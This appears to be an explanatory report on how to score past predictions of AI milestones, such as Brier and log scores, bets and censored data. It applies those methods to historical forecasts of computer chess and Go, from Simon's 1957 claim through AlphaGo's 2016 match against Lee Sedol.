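# How accurate were past predictions about AI in games, images and video?

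## How a prediction about an AI milestone is scored

Since the 1950s people have predicted when computers would beat the best humans at particular games, and more recently when they would produce particular kinds of images and video. Researchers named dates in talks and articles, some people bet money, and surveys and forecasting websites later collected thousands of probabilities. Many of the dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened.

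*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that nobody can grade forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people), because it had not arrived when the study was written. Games, images and video supply forecasts with known outcomes, but skill at those forecasts may not carry over. The study warns that people who do well on short, well-specified questions may do badly on long, fuzzy ones.

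In this report, a milestone is a specified thing that an AI system either has or has not done, such as beating a Go champion.

### The kinds of record

The easiest prediction to score is a probability for a yes/no question, such as a 70% chance that a program beats the world champion at a particular game before 2030. Surveys often ask for dates instead. A respondent might give a 10% chance of the milestone by 2022, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2045. People usually quote the median, here 2028, as the forecast.

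Some forecasters extend a trend. They plot a measured series, such as the playing strength of Go programs, draw a line through it and read off the year in which the line crosses the champion's level. This gives a single date, with no probability attached unless the forecaster also draws an error band around the line. A show of hands gives even less information. If 30 people in a room of 100 raise a hand for "within ten years", those 30 presumably think the milestone will probably be reached by then, but nobody has stated a probability, and the 30% is only the share of people who raised a hand.

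Other predictions take the form of bets or pooled forecasts. A bet reveals a limit on how likely each side thought the outcome was. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many people's probabilities into one, called the community prediction. On prediction markets such as Manifold, people trade shares in an outcome, and the price serves as a probability.

### Too early and too late

A forecast is too early if its date fell before the milestone, and too late if its date fell after it. If a forecast was too late, AI reached the milestone sooner than the forecaster expected.

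Suppose a researcher predicts in 2010 that a program will beat the best human at a board game in 2030, and a program does so in 2018. The timing error is the forecast date minus the actual date, 2030 − 2018, or +12 years. The researcher expected a wait of 20 years and the actual wait was 8, so the ratio of expected to actual wait is 20/8 = 2.5. If a colleague had predicted 2014, also in 2010, the timing error would be −4 years and the ratio 4/8 = 0.5.

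Both the error in years and the ratio of the expected wait to the actual wait are needed, because a four-year error is more significant when the wait is short. Someone who expected a wait of 44 years and saw one of 40 has an error of +4 years and a ratio of 1.1. Someone who expected 9 years and saw 5 has the same error but a ratio of 1.8.

### Scoring a probability

Timing error ignores how sure the forecaster was. Scoring rules take that into account, and the two common ones come from the middle of the twentieth century. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. For a yes/no question it is

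Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. The scorer then averages over questions. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened:

log score = ln(probability of the actual outcome)

Here is an invented forecaster with three questions.

| Probability of "yes" | What happened | Brier score | Log score |
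|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| 30% | yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 |
| 10% | no | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 |
| Average | | 0.18 | −0.51 |

Lower Brier scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, and random probabilities score 0.33 on average, as Metaculus notes in an analysis of its AI questions. With the log score as written here, higher is better. Perfect foresight again scores 0, and forecasting 50% every time scores −0.69. Some authors flip the sign of one score or the other, so readers have to check whether higher or lower is better before comparing two studies.

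The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher on the log score. If the event does not happen, that forecast scores −6.9 instead of −4.6. The Brier scores for the same mistake are almost equal (0.998 and 0.980) because the Brier score can never go above 1. A 0% forecast for an event that then happens has a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. Metaculus' "Baseline" score is a rescaled log score on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if right and −132 if wrong.

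Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best score on average by stating what they really believe. A rule that uses the probability given to the correct outcome as the score is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who gives the true probability of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. Even under a proper rule, *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes how a winner-takes-all prize gives people in second or third place near the end of a contest reason to gamble on extreme forecasts.

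Calibration is a narrower idea. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To check this, a scorer groups forecasts into bins, such as all those between 60% and 80%, and counts how many in each bin came true. Good calibration alone is not very useful. If 40 of 100 possible events happen, a forecaster who gave every event a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Suppose another forecaster gave a 70% chance to fifty of the events, of which 35 happened, and a 10% chance to the other fifty, of which 5 happened. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.15, because the forecasts also separate likely events from unlikely ones, a quality statisticians call resolution.

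The same arithmetic makes it risky to compare scores across different sets of questions. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains one day in ten, scores 0.09 without knowing any meteorology. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. A scorer can instead compare each forecast with a simple alternative on the same questions, such as a constant 50%, the historical frequency, or a straight extension of the trend.

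When forecasters disagree, their average forecast always gets a better Brier score than they do on average, whatever the outcome. If one person says 20%, another says 80%, and the event happens, their scores are 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Beating the average member therefore doesn't by itself show that a crowd has special insight, and a fair test of a pooled forecast needs a stronger comparison.

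### Scoring a date

A date forecast contains many yes/no forecasts. The respondent who gave 10% by the end of 2022, 50% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2045 also implicitly gave a probability for every day in between. The scorer picks a day, reads off the probability that the milestone would have happened by then, and applies the Brier score as usual. For the end of 2025, that probability is 30% if it rises evenly from point to point. If the milestone came in June 2025, the scorer compares the 30% with an outcome of yes.

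| Cut-off (end of year) | Probability by then | Had it happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| 2025 | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| 2028 | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 2045 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |

The same forecast can therefore score anywhere from excellent to poor, depending on the cut-off. A scorer who knows the outcome can choose the year that suits their argument, so the cut-off should be one that somebody fixed beforehand or a round interval, such as ten years after the survey. The alternative is to average the Brier score over every possible cut-off in a range, which gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS gives credit for a near miss, but extending the range to 2100 adds decades of cut-offs on which nearly everyone is right, which makes the forecasts look more accurate.

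### What a bet reveals

Suppose Ann bets $300 against Ben's $100 that a milestone will come before 2030. If Ann thinks its probability is p, she expects to win 100p dollars and lose 300(1 − p) dollars, so she expects to profit only if p is above 75%. Ben expects to profit only if his own estimate is below 75%. The bet therefore implies that Ann's estimate is between 75% and 100%, and that Ben's is anywhere from 0% to 75%. Ben may think the milestone is nearly impossible, or he may think it is quite likely but still find the odds favorable.

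So nobody can compute an exact Brier score for either of them. If the milestone is reached, we will know only that Ann's score is at most 0.0625 and Ben's is at least 0.0625. Even these bounds assume that both bet only to make money. People who bet in public may also want to make a point, and might accept slightly unfavorable odds to do so.

The size of a stake could in principle narrow the range of probabilities that a bettor might believe. Under the Kelly betting rule, which MacKay explains with a biased coin, a gambler offered even money on an event of probability p should stake the fraction 2p − 1 of their bank, the total they have to gamble with. A bettor who follows this rule and stakes a fifth of their bank therefore believes the event is 60% likely. Readers can calculate this only if the bettor has published the size of the bank.

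### Milestones that have not happened

Some forecasts are about milestones that AI has not yet reached. If someone predicted in 2010 that a milestone would come in 2020, and it still has not come in December 2026, the forecast is already six years too early and the error may grow. The ratio of the predicted wait to the actual wait is at most 10/16, or about 0.6. A forecast of 2040 for the same milestone has no timing error yet.

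When all anyone knows is that a milestone's date lies beyond a cut-off, statisticians call the data right-censored. They have long dealt with such data in medicine and engineering, where some patients and machines outlast the study. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) points out that the usual scores cannot be applied directly to these data because they need the actual date. One way around this is to censor the forecast too, by combining all the probability it gave to dates after the cut-off into a single "not yet" outcome, and then score the censored forecast. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies methods of this kind to forecasts of river floods and strong winds from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology.

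Leaving out unreached milestones is much worse than scoring them roughly. Suppose that in 2016 a panel gave each of ten milestones a 30% chance of happening by 2026 and a median date of 2036, and that four had happened by 2026. The panel expected three by then, so its forecasts were close. Someone who counted only the four reached milestones would conclude that the panel badly underrated AI, because all four forecasts were too late, but any milestone reached by 2026 would have made a 2036 forecast too late.

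### Loose wording

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts to grade and found that many were too vague. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that passed IQ tests and did nothing else. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is clearly right or wrong. Forecasters were often just as vague about their confidence, using words like "possibly" and "likely" instead of numbers. This makes their records hard to score, because someone whose predictions come true half the time was overconfident if they were 90% sure of each one, but not if they were 50% sure.

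Game milestones are easier to score than image or video milestones because a game has a winner, but "beats the champion" still leaves open whether the program must win one game or a match, and under what time limits. A forecast about video also has to specify how long the video must be, how many attempts the system gets, and who judges the result. Forecasting platforms settle such questions in advance with written resolution criteria. Without them, the scorer has to interpret the forecast after learning the result, and a generous reading can make a wrong forecast count as correct. If a strict and a loose reading give different dates, it is better to report both. Muehlhauser notes that even a vague forecast can be judged if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict.

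In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) recorded how much interpretation each old forecast needed before they could measure it. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Muehlhauser was not convinced by their random-guessing baseline.

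### Which day's forecast to score

Forecasters on a prediction platform can update their forecasts until a question closes. Suppose the crowd's forecast starts at 20% and rises to 97% by the last day, after a laboratory announces a result. If the answer is yes, the opening forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 and the final one a score of 0.0009. The final score mostly reflects how forecasters responded to the announcement. Testing whether they anticipated the milestone requires scoring an early forecast, taken at a time fixed in advance.

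In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out that the ordinary Brier score in forecasting tournaments averages over the days since a person's first forecast, so it rewards people who wait until the question gets easier. They tested alternatives on 498 geopolitical questions and 9,694 forecasters, and recommend a version that counts later errors more heavily, because mistakes are less excusable when there is more evidence. This is sensible for ranking people, but it suits the study of AI milestones less well, because that study is concerned with how things looked years ahead.

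A milestone question such as "Will it happen by 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day, but as no only at the end. A forecaster could exploit this by predicting 99% at first and a low figure later, since an early resolution can only be a yes. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a man may lose his job either this week, after a review, or at the end of the year. If the average covers only the days before the question resolves, honest forecasting has an expected score of +36 points, and the exploit has +68. Metaculus therefore scores the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros, which changes the expected scores to +56 for honest forecasting and +48 for the exploit. The added zeros also mean that a forecaster who was right about a milestone that came early can get a surprisingly small score.

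### The predictions people remember

Most arguments Muehlhauser had seen about long-range forecasting were anecdotal. Believers listed a few old forecasts that looked prescient, and skeptics listed a few that failed badly. Either list is easy to make. If 200 people each pick a year at random from a span of 40, about five will pick the right one, and people may later quote only those five. A famous blunder is also weak evidence if forty more accurate statements from the same period have been forgotten.

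To avoid selecting predictions by how they turned out, scorers can choose a complete set, such as every answer to a survey or every question in a platform's AI category, before looking at the results. No such set exists for the early decades. The forecasts that survive are largely those somebody found worth repeating, so even a careful count of them is better evidence about individual cases than about how well people in general predicted.

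### Luck and skill

Even with a complete pool, a small number of questions cannot show who forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and another is always off by 0.1. On average, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.1², or 0.01 per question. But for events near 50%, the gap between their scores on a single question varies by about 0.1 in either direction, depending on the outcome. Over 100 questions, the variation in the average gap shrinks to 0.01, so the two mean scores must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, which is also MacKay's rule of thumb. The real difference in skill is only half that, so detecting it would take about 400 questions. With ten questions, the threshold is about 0.06.

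Those sums assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often are not. Five questions about image generators may all depend on whether one laboratory releases a good model before December. If the errors on twenty questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the set holds about as much information as two independent questions. According to its statistical appendix, *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast, also treats questions as independent in its tests, and may therefore overstate how sure anyone can be that one system is better than another. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. A person who predicted three related milestones correctly gets the same score whether they had deep insight or held one optimistic opinion at the right time.

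## Chess and Go forecasts from the 1950s to 2015

Chess was the first game for which leading researchers named a date. At a 1957 meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, Herbert Simon presented four predictions he had made with Allen Newell, including that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage and Simon's evidence for it: one computer played a fair game of checkers, several others played chess at a rudimentary level, and a machine in Illinois composed music. Simon also cited the speed of research, but nobody yet had measurements of playing strength over time from which to extrapolate.

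IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the forecast of 1967 was 30 years too early. The expected wait was 10 years and the actual one was 40. The forecast's literal wording is harder to score, because Deep Blue won a match against the champion but did not take the title, and because the forecast made an exception for computers barred by the rules. Even with that exception, the forecast was wrong about 1967, since programs of that time were nowhere near champion strength.

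In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position.

### The Levy bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI, at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy responded by predicting that a program could beat Levy within ten years. According to Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, Levy offered to bet £500 (then $1,250) that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the final stake as £1,000, while the Chessprogramming wiki says the stake more than doubled as other researchers joined, including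 Seymour Papert of MIT.

Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match before 1977, because no program was good enough. The deciding match took place in August 1978 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, his opponent was CHESS 4.7, the strongest program of the day, which ran on a CDC Cyber 176 mainframe. Levy won 3.5 to 1.5.

The bet was at even money, so if both sides bet only to make a profit, McCarthy put the chance of a computer win above 50% and Levy put it below. Levy's Brier score is then at most 0.25 and McCarthy's at least 0.25. The milestone was also much easier than Simon's, because Levy was an International Master, the title below grandmaster. Levy lost a match to the program Deep Thought in 1989, so McCarthy's date was 11 years too early, with a ratio of 10/21, or about 0.5. If the bet had been about the world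 champion, 1978 would have been 19 years too early.

Levy won the bet, but he forecast poorly on the larger question of whether a computer could become world champion. He had once said that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. Standpoint reports that after the match he was surprised by how well the program had played and said, "Now, nothing would surprise me."

### Chess forecasts after 1980

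Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system and the chess machine Belle, later described a poll from around 1980 about when a computer would beat the world champion. He recalled being the only pessimist, with a forecast of 2011. That was 14 years too late, since a computer won in 1997, about 17 years after the poll rather than 31.

Thompson's account of his own forecast, told decades later, is weak evidence, but a record from the time supports it. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a message to an online chess group in November 1981, gave Thompson's estimate as 25 to 30 years, which means 2006 to 2011, and the writer's own as 25 to 40 years. The year Thompson remembered was the late end of his range. His story leaves out how the other people in the poll answered. Someone who said 1985 would have been 12 years too early, nearly as far off as Thompson, whose forecast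 was too late.

The 1981 message also gives the reason for the long estimates. The best programs, Belle and Cray Blitz, were "just barely masters", and Thompson thought that their method, searching every line of play to a fixed depth, might have reached its limit. The writer expected that a champion program would also need a huge database of chess patterns. But the method could still improve a great deal. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that each extra ply (a move by one player) added 200 to 300 rating points, and that the world champion was rated about 2900.

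Those figures allow a rough extrapolation. A master is rated about 2200, so a program at that level needed another 700 points to match the champion, or between 2.3 and 3.5 plies. With standard pruning of hopeless lines, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six. If computers double in speed every two years, they can search that much deeper after 12 to 18 years, which puts a champion program between 1993 and 1999. This calculation was made in hindsight, and Deep Blue also relied on custom chips and a better way of judging positions. Still, extending the measured relation between depth and strength gives a much better date than the experts' feeling that the method had reached its limits.

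Experts were still divided in 1984, when a panel at an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. By the end of the decade machines had beaten grandmasters, and forecasters expected a computer champion much sooner. Just after Kasparov beat the computer Deep Thought, Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) quoted an ACM representative, Jim Adams, who expected a computer champion within four years. It took seven, so Adams was three years too early, with a ratio of 4/7, or about 0.6.

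In 1990 Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg, specialists in computer games, made the most systematic forecast of the period. They predicted how well programs would play 16 games in 2000, placing each game in one of five classes: solved (meaning the result of perfect play is known), stronger than the human champion, equal to the champion, grandmaster, and amateur. Van den Herik and two colleagues checked the predictions in a 2002 paper. *Games solved*, Tsan-sheng Hsu's 2013 lecture slides on that paper, lists the predictions beside later results.

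The list was mostly right. It put chess programs at champion level by 2000, and Deep Blue reached that level in 1997. It put Othello programs above the champion, and one beat him 6–0 in 1997. Of the five games listed as solved by 2000, researchers had already solved two when the forecast was made, solved two more by 1995, and solved the last, awari, in 2002. They also solved renju, a relative of five-in-a-row, in 2000, although the list had only put programs above the champion. The list put programs for full-board Go at amateur level, which was correct but hard to get wrong, since "amateur" covers everyone from casual players to those close to professional strength.

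This record deserves more weight than the famous single predictions because the whole list was fixed in advance and nobody selected the successes afterwards. A second list, made in 2000, was also mostly sensible about which games would be solved by 2010. Researchers solved awari and checkers in time, but not full-size Othello. Both lists covered only the next ten years and predicted levels of play, which is easier than predicting the year in which a champion will lose.

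### Go after Deep Blue

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 200 choices at a typical turn, several times as many as in chess, and it is hard to tell who is ahead partway through a game. Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades and then up through the dan grades, so 1 kyu is just below 1 dan. A gap of one amateur rank equals roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Professionals have their own dan grades, from 1 to 9.

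After Deep Blue's win in 1997, a New York Times reporter asked why Go was still out of reach. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, answered that it may be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The reporter revisited the remark almost 20 years later in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Taken as a forecast of 2097, Hut's remark was 81 years too late, and the wait he expected was about five times the actual one. The remark became famous because it was so far off, but Hut said only "may", and he was neither a Go programmer nor stating a median.

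The Foresight Exchange, an early online prediction market, produced a much better forecast that same summer. In August, Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that its players gave about a 60% chance of a computer becoming Go champion before 2020. That price has a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and a log score of −0.51, both better than a constant 50% forecast would have scored. If the probability rose evenly over the period, it passed 50% in the spring of 2016, within weeks of AlphaGo's win. The close timing is partly luck, since the price came from one day and the even rise is an assumption, but the players clearly had a more realistic view than the people newspapers were quoting.

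### The Tromp–Cook bet

Darren Cook, a software developer, surveyed Go programmers and others in 1997 about when a program would reach 1 dan, the lowest dan rank. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher ranked 1 kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic and doubted that people would give the same ones with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted for $1,000.

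The terms left many details open, and the two men settled them in 2010, according to the website computer-go.info. They cut the match to at most seven games, with 90 minutes per player plus overtime. The original agreement allowed any hardware that Cook could bring to the site. They later agreed that a $5,000 limit was reasonable, and that Cook could connect to a remote computer from the third game onward. They played in London at the end of December 2010, and Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0.

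Cook's forecast was more accurate than the score suggests. Tromp had improved since 1997 and by 2010 had been a European 2 dan for years, so Cook needed a stronger program than the survey had asked about. The strongest candidate, a Japanese program called Zen, already had a rating that suggested it could beat Tromp, but its author declined to enter it. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Tromp played a rematch against Zen in January 2012 and lost 3–1. Measured against that result, Cook's deadline was only about one year too early after a wait of 14 years.

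### Hsu's forecast of 2007

Go programs improved quickly after 2006 because of a new method, Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays thousands of partly random games from each candidate move, counts how often they end in a win, and spends more time on the moves that do well, so it needs no formula for judging a half-finished board. These programs also got stronger on faster computers, unlike most older ones.

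Feng-hsiung Hsu took a different route in 2007 and proposed to repeat what had worked for Deep Blue. In the IEEE Spectrum article he wrote that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", and gave the arithmetic:

- Two kinds of pruning would cut the effective number of choices per move to about the fourth root of 200, or fewer than four. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could then look 12 plies ahead in Go.
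- Judging each final position would cost up to a million further positions, because the program has to work out which groups of stones can be captured.
- A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, 480 such chips would give another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in hardware a third. Together they make a factor of a million, enough to pay for the judging.

Hsu's deadline was 2017 and AlphaGo won in 2016, so his date was excellent, but his explanation was wrong. Nobody built the million-fold machine, and AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to judge positions and suggest moves. Scoring the forecast only on timing would give Hsu full credit even though his main argument failed. He was right in general that heavy computation would succeed at Go, at a time when, by his account, all the leading Go programmers belittled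 brute force.

### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012, 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, attended the ACM's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. In a show of hands there on when a computer would beat the best Go players, one person indicated less than ten years. AlphaGo won less than four years later. People have since retold the show of hands as "0 of 33 Turing Award winners" expecting the milestone within a decade.

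The evidence is much weaker than the retelling suggests. The question was unclear, so people may have had different milestones in mind. Many did not vote, which doesn't mean they expected a long wait. Thompson's remarks had also influenced those who did, so their votes were not independent opinions. If only 12 of the 33 had voted, for example, we would not know what the other 21 expected, yet the retelling counts all of them as wrong.

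A show of hands also hides how unsure people are. If everyone in the room had thought a computer had a 40% chance of winning within ten years, no one would have raised a hand for "under ten years", just as if they had all thought it impossible. But the 40% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.36, while a 0% forecast would have a score of 1. We can conclude only that those who voted for a longer wait were at least six years too late, and that few people there were ready to predict an early win in public. The people in the room were also distinguished computer scientists, but most had never worked on Go.

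### Estimates from 2014

Rémi Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search with his program Crazy Stone, was in a far better position to judge. For an article published in May 2014, a reporter asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. That pointed to 2024, eight years after Lee Sedol's defeat, and made the expected wait five times the actual one. Coulom may have meant only a win over any professional, which happened even sooner, in October 2015, when AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a match that Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes.

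The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure in *Superintelligence* (2014). He noted that the Go program Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012 and that programs were gaining about one dan a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

Other specialists gave no date, so the timing of their forecasts can't be scored. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who worked on Go programs, wrote in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that progress had slowed over the past few years but that programs would "eventually" match the best humans. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, turned out to matter, but a 2012 book on the subject, quoted by den Hengst, judged it poorly suited to Go because a program could hardly learn to value positions accurately. AlphaGo learned to do this with deep neural networks.

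### Extending the trend in Go strength

Anyone could have tried a simple extrapolation in 2012. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists Zen's rank on the KGS Go server as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Call that about one stone a year, to be cautious. In March 2012 Zen also beat a 9-dan professional, first with a handicap of five stones and then with four, so the remaining gap was under five stones. At one stone a year, the program closes the gap in about five years:

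2012 + 5/1 = 2017

Bostrom started from almost the same trend and arrived at 2022 or 2024, depending on whether the decade begins with his data or with his book. He did not show his calculation, but counting one rank per year gives his answer. From 6 dan there is one step to 7 dan, the top of the usual amateur scale, and then nine professional grades, which makes ten steps and ten years. But the steps are not equal. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the top ranks seem to lie closer together than the lower ones. The nine professional grades span only about three stones. A program that gains a stone a year passes through several of them each year, so counting by rank added about five years to Bostrom's forecast.

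The 2017 figure was calculated after AlphaGo's win, when the right answer was already known. This is a serious problem because many different trend lines fit the data from those years. Zen's rank in 2009 is also disputed, since computer-go.info gives it as 3 dan. Handicap games against professionals offer another measure. In 2008 a program needed nine stones to beat a professional. The best programs needed four in both 2012 and mid-2014. In March 2016 Zen won with three, according to computer-go.info.

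| Series extended | Stones gained per year | Stones left | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen's rank, 1 dan (2009) to 5 dan (2012) | 1.3 | 5 | about 2016 |
| Zen's rank, 3 dan (2009) to 5 dan (2012) | 0.7 | 5 | about 2019 |
| Handicap, nine stones (2008) to four (2012) | 1.25 | 4 | about 2015 |
| Handicap, nine stones (2008) to four (2014) | 0.8 | 4 | about 2019 |
| Handicap, four stones (2012) to three (2016) | 0.25 | 3 | about 2028 |

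Someone who already knows the result can choose a trend line that fits it. The measurements are also rough. The handicaps come from a few games against different professionals. In the comments on *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, several players argued that 5 dan on the KGS server was worth only about 3 dan in European tournaments. Two extra stones would have moved the forecast date from 2017 to 2019.

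The slowdown also makes Coulom's estimate look more reasonable than its error suggests. In 2014 he could see that the best programs had been stuck at four stones for two years. Closing that gap in ten years required gaining 0.4 stones a year, faster than they improved between 2012 and 2016. He was wrong because AlphaGo introduced a new method, which is also why the 2017 forecast was nearly right. On their existing trend, the older programs would have closed the gap years after 2017.

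The objection only partly undermines the method. The ranks and handicap results were public in 2012, and all but one of the lines in the table reach champion level before 2020. Even the lines that use the slower data were closer than Coulom's or Bostrom's forecasts. So a careful forecaster could have said "probably between 2015 and 2020" and been right. But that forecast is hypothetical, so it doesn't count as a correct prediction. Hsu's is the only calculation of this kind here that was published in advance with a date as early as 2017.

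### Timing errors

The table uses 1997 for the chess champion and 2016 for Go. Grace prefers 2017 for Go, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Using that date would lower each error against AlphaGo by one year. The table lists a forecast of "within ten years" at the last year it allows, so Hsu's forecast has a positive error even though it came true.

| Forecast | Made | Date forecast | Actual date | Timing error (years) | Expected wait / actual wait |
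|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | −30 | 0.25 |
| McCarthy, program beats Levy | 1968 | 1978 | 1989 | −11 | 0.5 |
| Thompson, chess champion, as he recalled it | about 1980 | 2011 | 1997 | +14 | 1.8 |
| Thompson, chess champion, as mclure reported it | 1981 | 2006–2011 | 1997 | +9 to +14 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Adams, chess champion | 1990 | 1994 | 1997 | −3 | 0.6 |
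| Hut, computer beats humans at Go | 1997 | 2097 | 2016 | +81 | 5.3 |
| Cook, program beats Tromp | 1997 | end of 2010 | January 2012 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Go champion | 2007 | 2017 | 2016 | +1 | 1.1 |
| Show of hands, those who said over ten years | 2012 | after 2022 | 2016 | over +6 | over 2.5 |
| Coulom, win without a handicap | 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | +8 | 5 |
| Bostrom, Go champion, counted from his book | 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | +8 | 5 |
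| Trend in stones, calculated afterwards | 2012 data | 2017 | 2016 | +1 | 1.25 |

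## AlphaGo and the first online forecasts, 2015 to 2017

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in London in October 2015. DeepMind kept the result secret until Nature published its paper on the program on 27 January 2016, so for more than three months people were still forecasting something that had already happened. The result left doubt about whether AlphaGo could beat the best players. Fan was a 2-dan professional and had won two of five faster, informal games against AlphaGo, while its next opponent, Lee Sedol, was a 9-dan who had dominated Go for a decade.

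Lee and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. There was no handicap, and each player had two hours plus overtime. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, by DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), reported on each game as it ended. AlphaGo won the match by winning the first three games. Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth.

### A 90% forecast with a negative score

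Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015, two months after Fan's secret defeat, and closed on 1 March. The 131 forecasters ended at 90%, and the answer was yes. Yet the community's baseline score was −4.4, worse than the 0 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

The score is an average over all 70 days on which the question was open, and 36 of them came before the announcement. When the answer is yes, a forecast of probability p earns

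daily score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

so a day at 90% earns +85 and a day at 20% earns −132. Five weeks of low forecasts were enough to cancel five weeks of high ones.

The score also helps show how low the early forecasts were. Some people who later looked at the graph put the level before the announcement at roughly 20%, while the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), put it at 30%. If the community forecast had stayed at one level for the first 36 days and at 90% for the other 34, a first level of 20% would give an average score of −27, and 30% would give +3. The actual score of −4.4 corresponds to 27%. This is approximate because the real forecast moved within each period, but it suggests that 20% is too low as an average for the first 36 days.

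Alexander explains that the forecast did not reach 100% because people disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. In addition, the match took place in 2015, but the question was about 2016.

A 27% chance for a single year was not a pessimistic forecast, because the same chance every year would make the median wait for a first win a little over two years. Also assuming a constant yearly chance, someone with a median of ten years would have given 2016 only about 7%.

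### Forecasts for the match against Lee

On the day of the announcement, Nature published predictions from Go players and researchers, which Scientific American reprinted in *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Jonathan Schaeffer, who in 2014 had expected programs to match the best humans "eventually", now thought it quite possible that AlphaGo would do so "within a year or two". He would still have bet on Lee to win the March match. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience, and experience had mattered a lot in chess and checkers. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. David Silver of DeepMind gave no odds but said the team would be "very disappointed" to lose.

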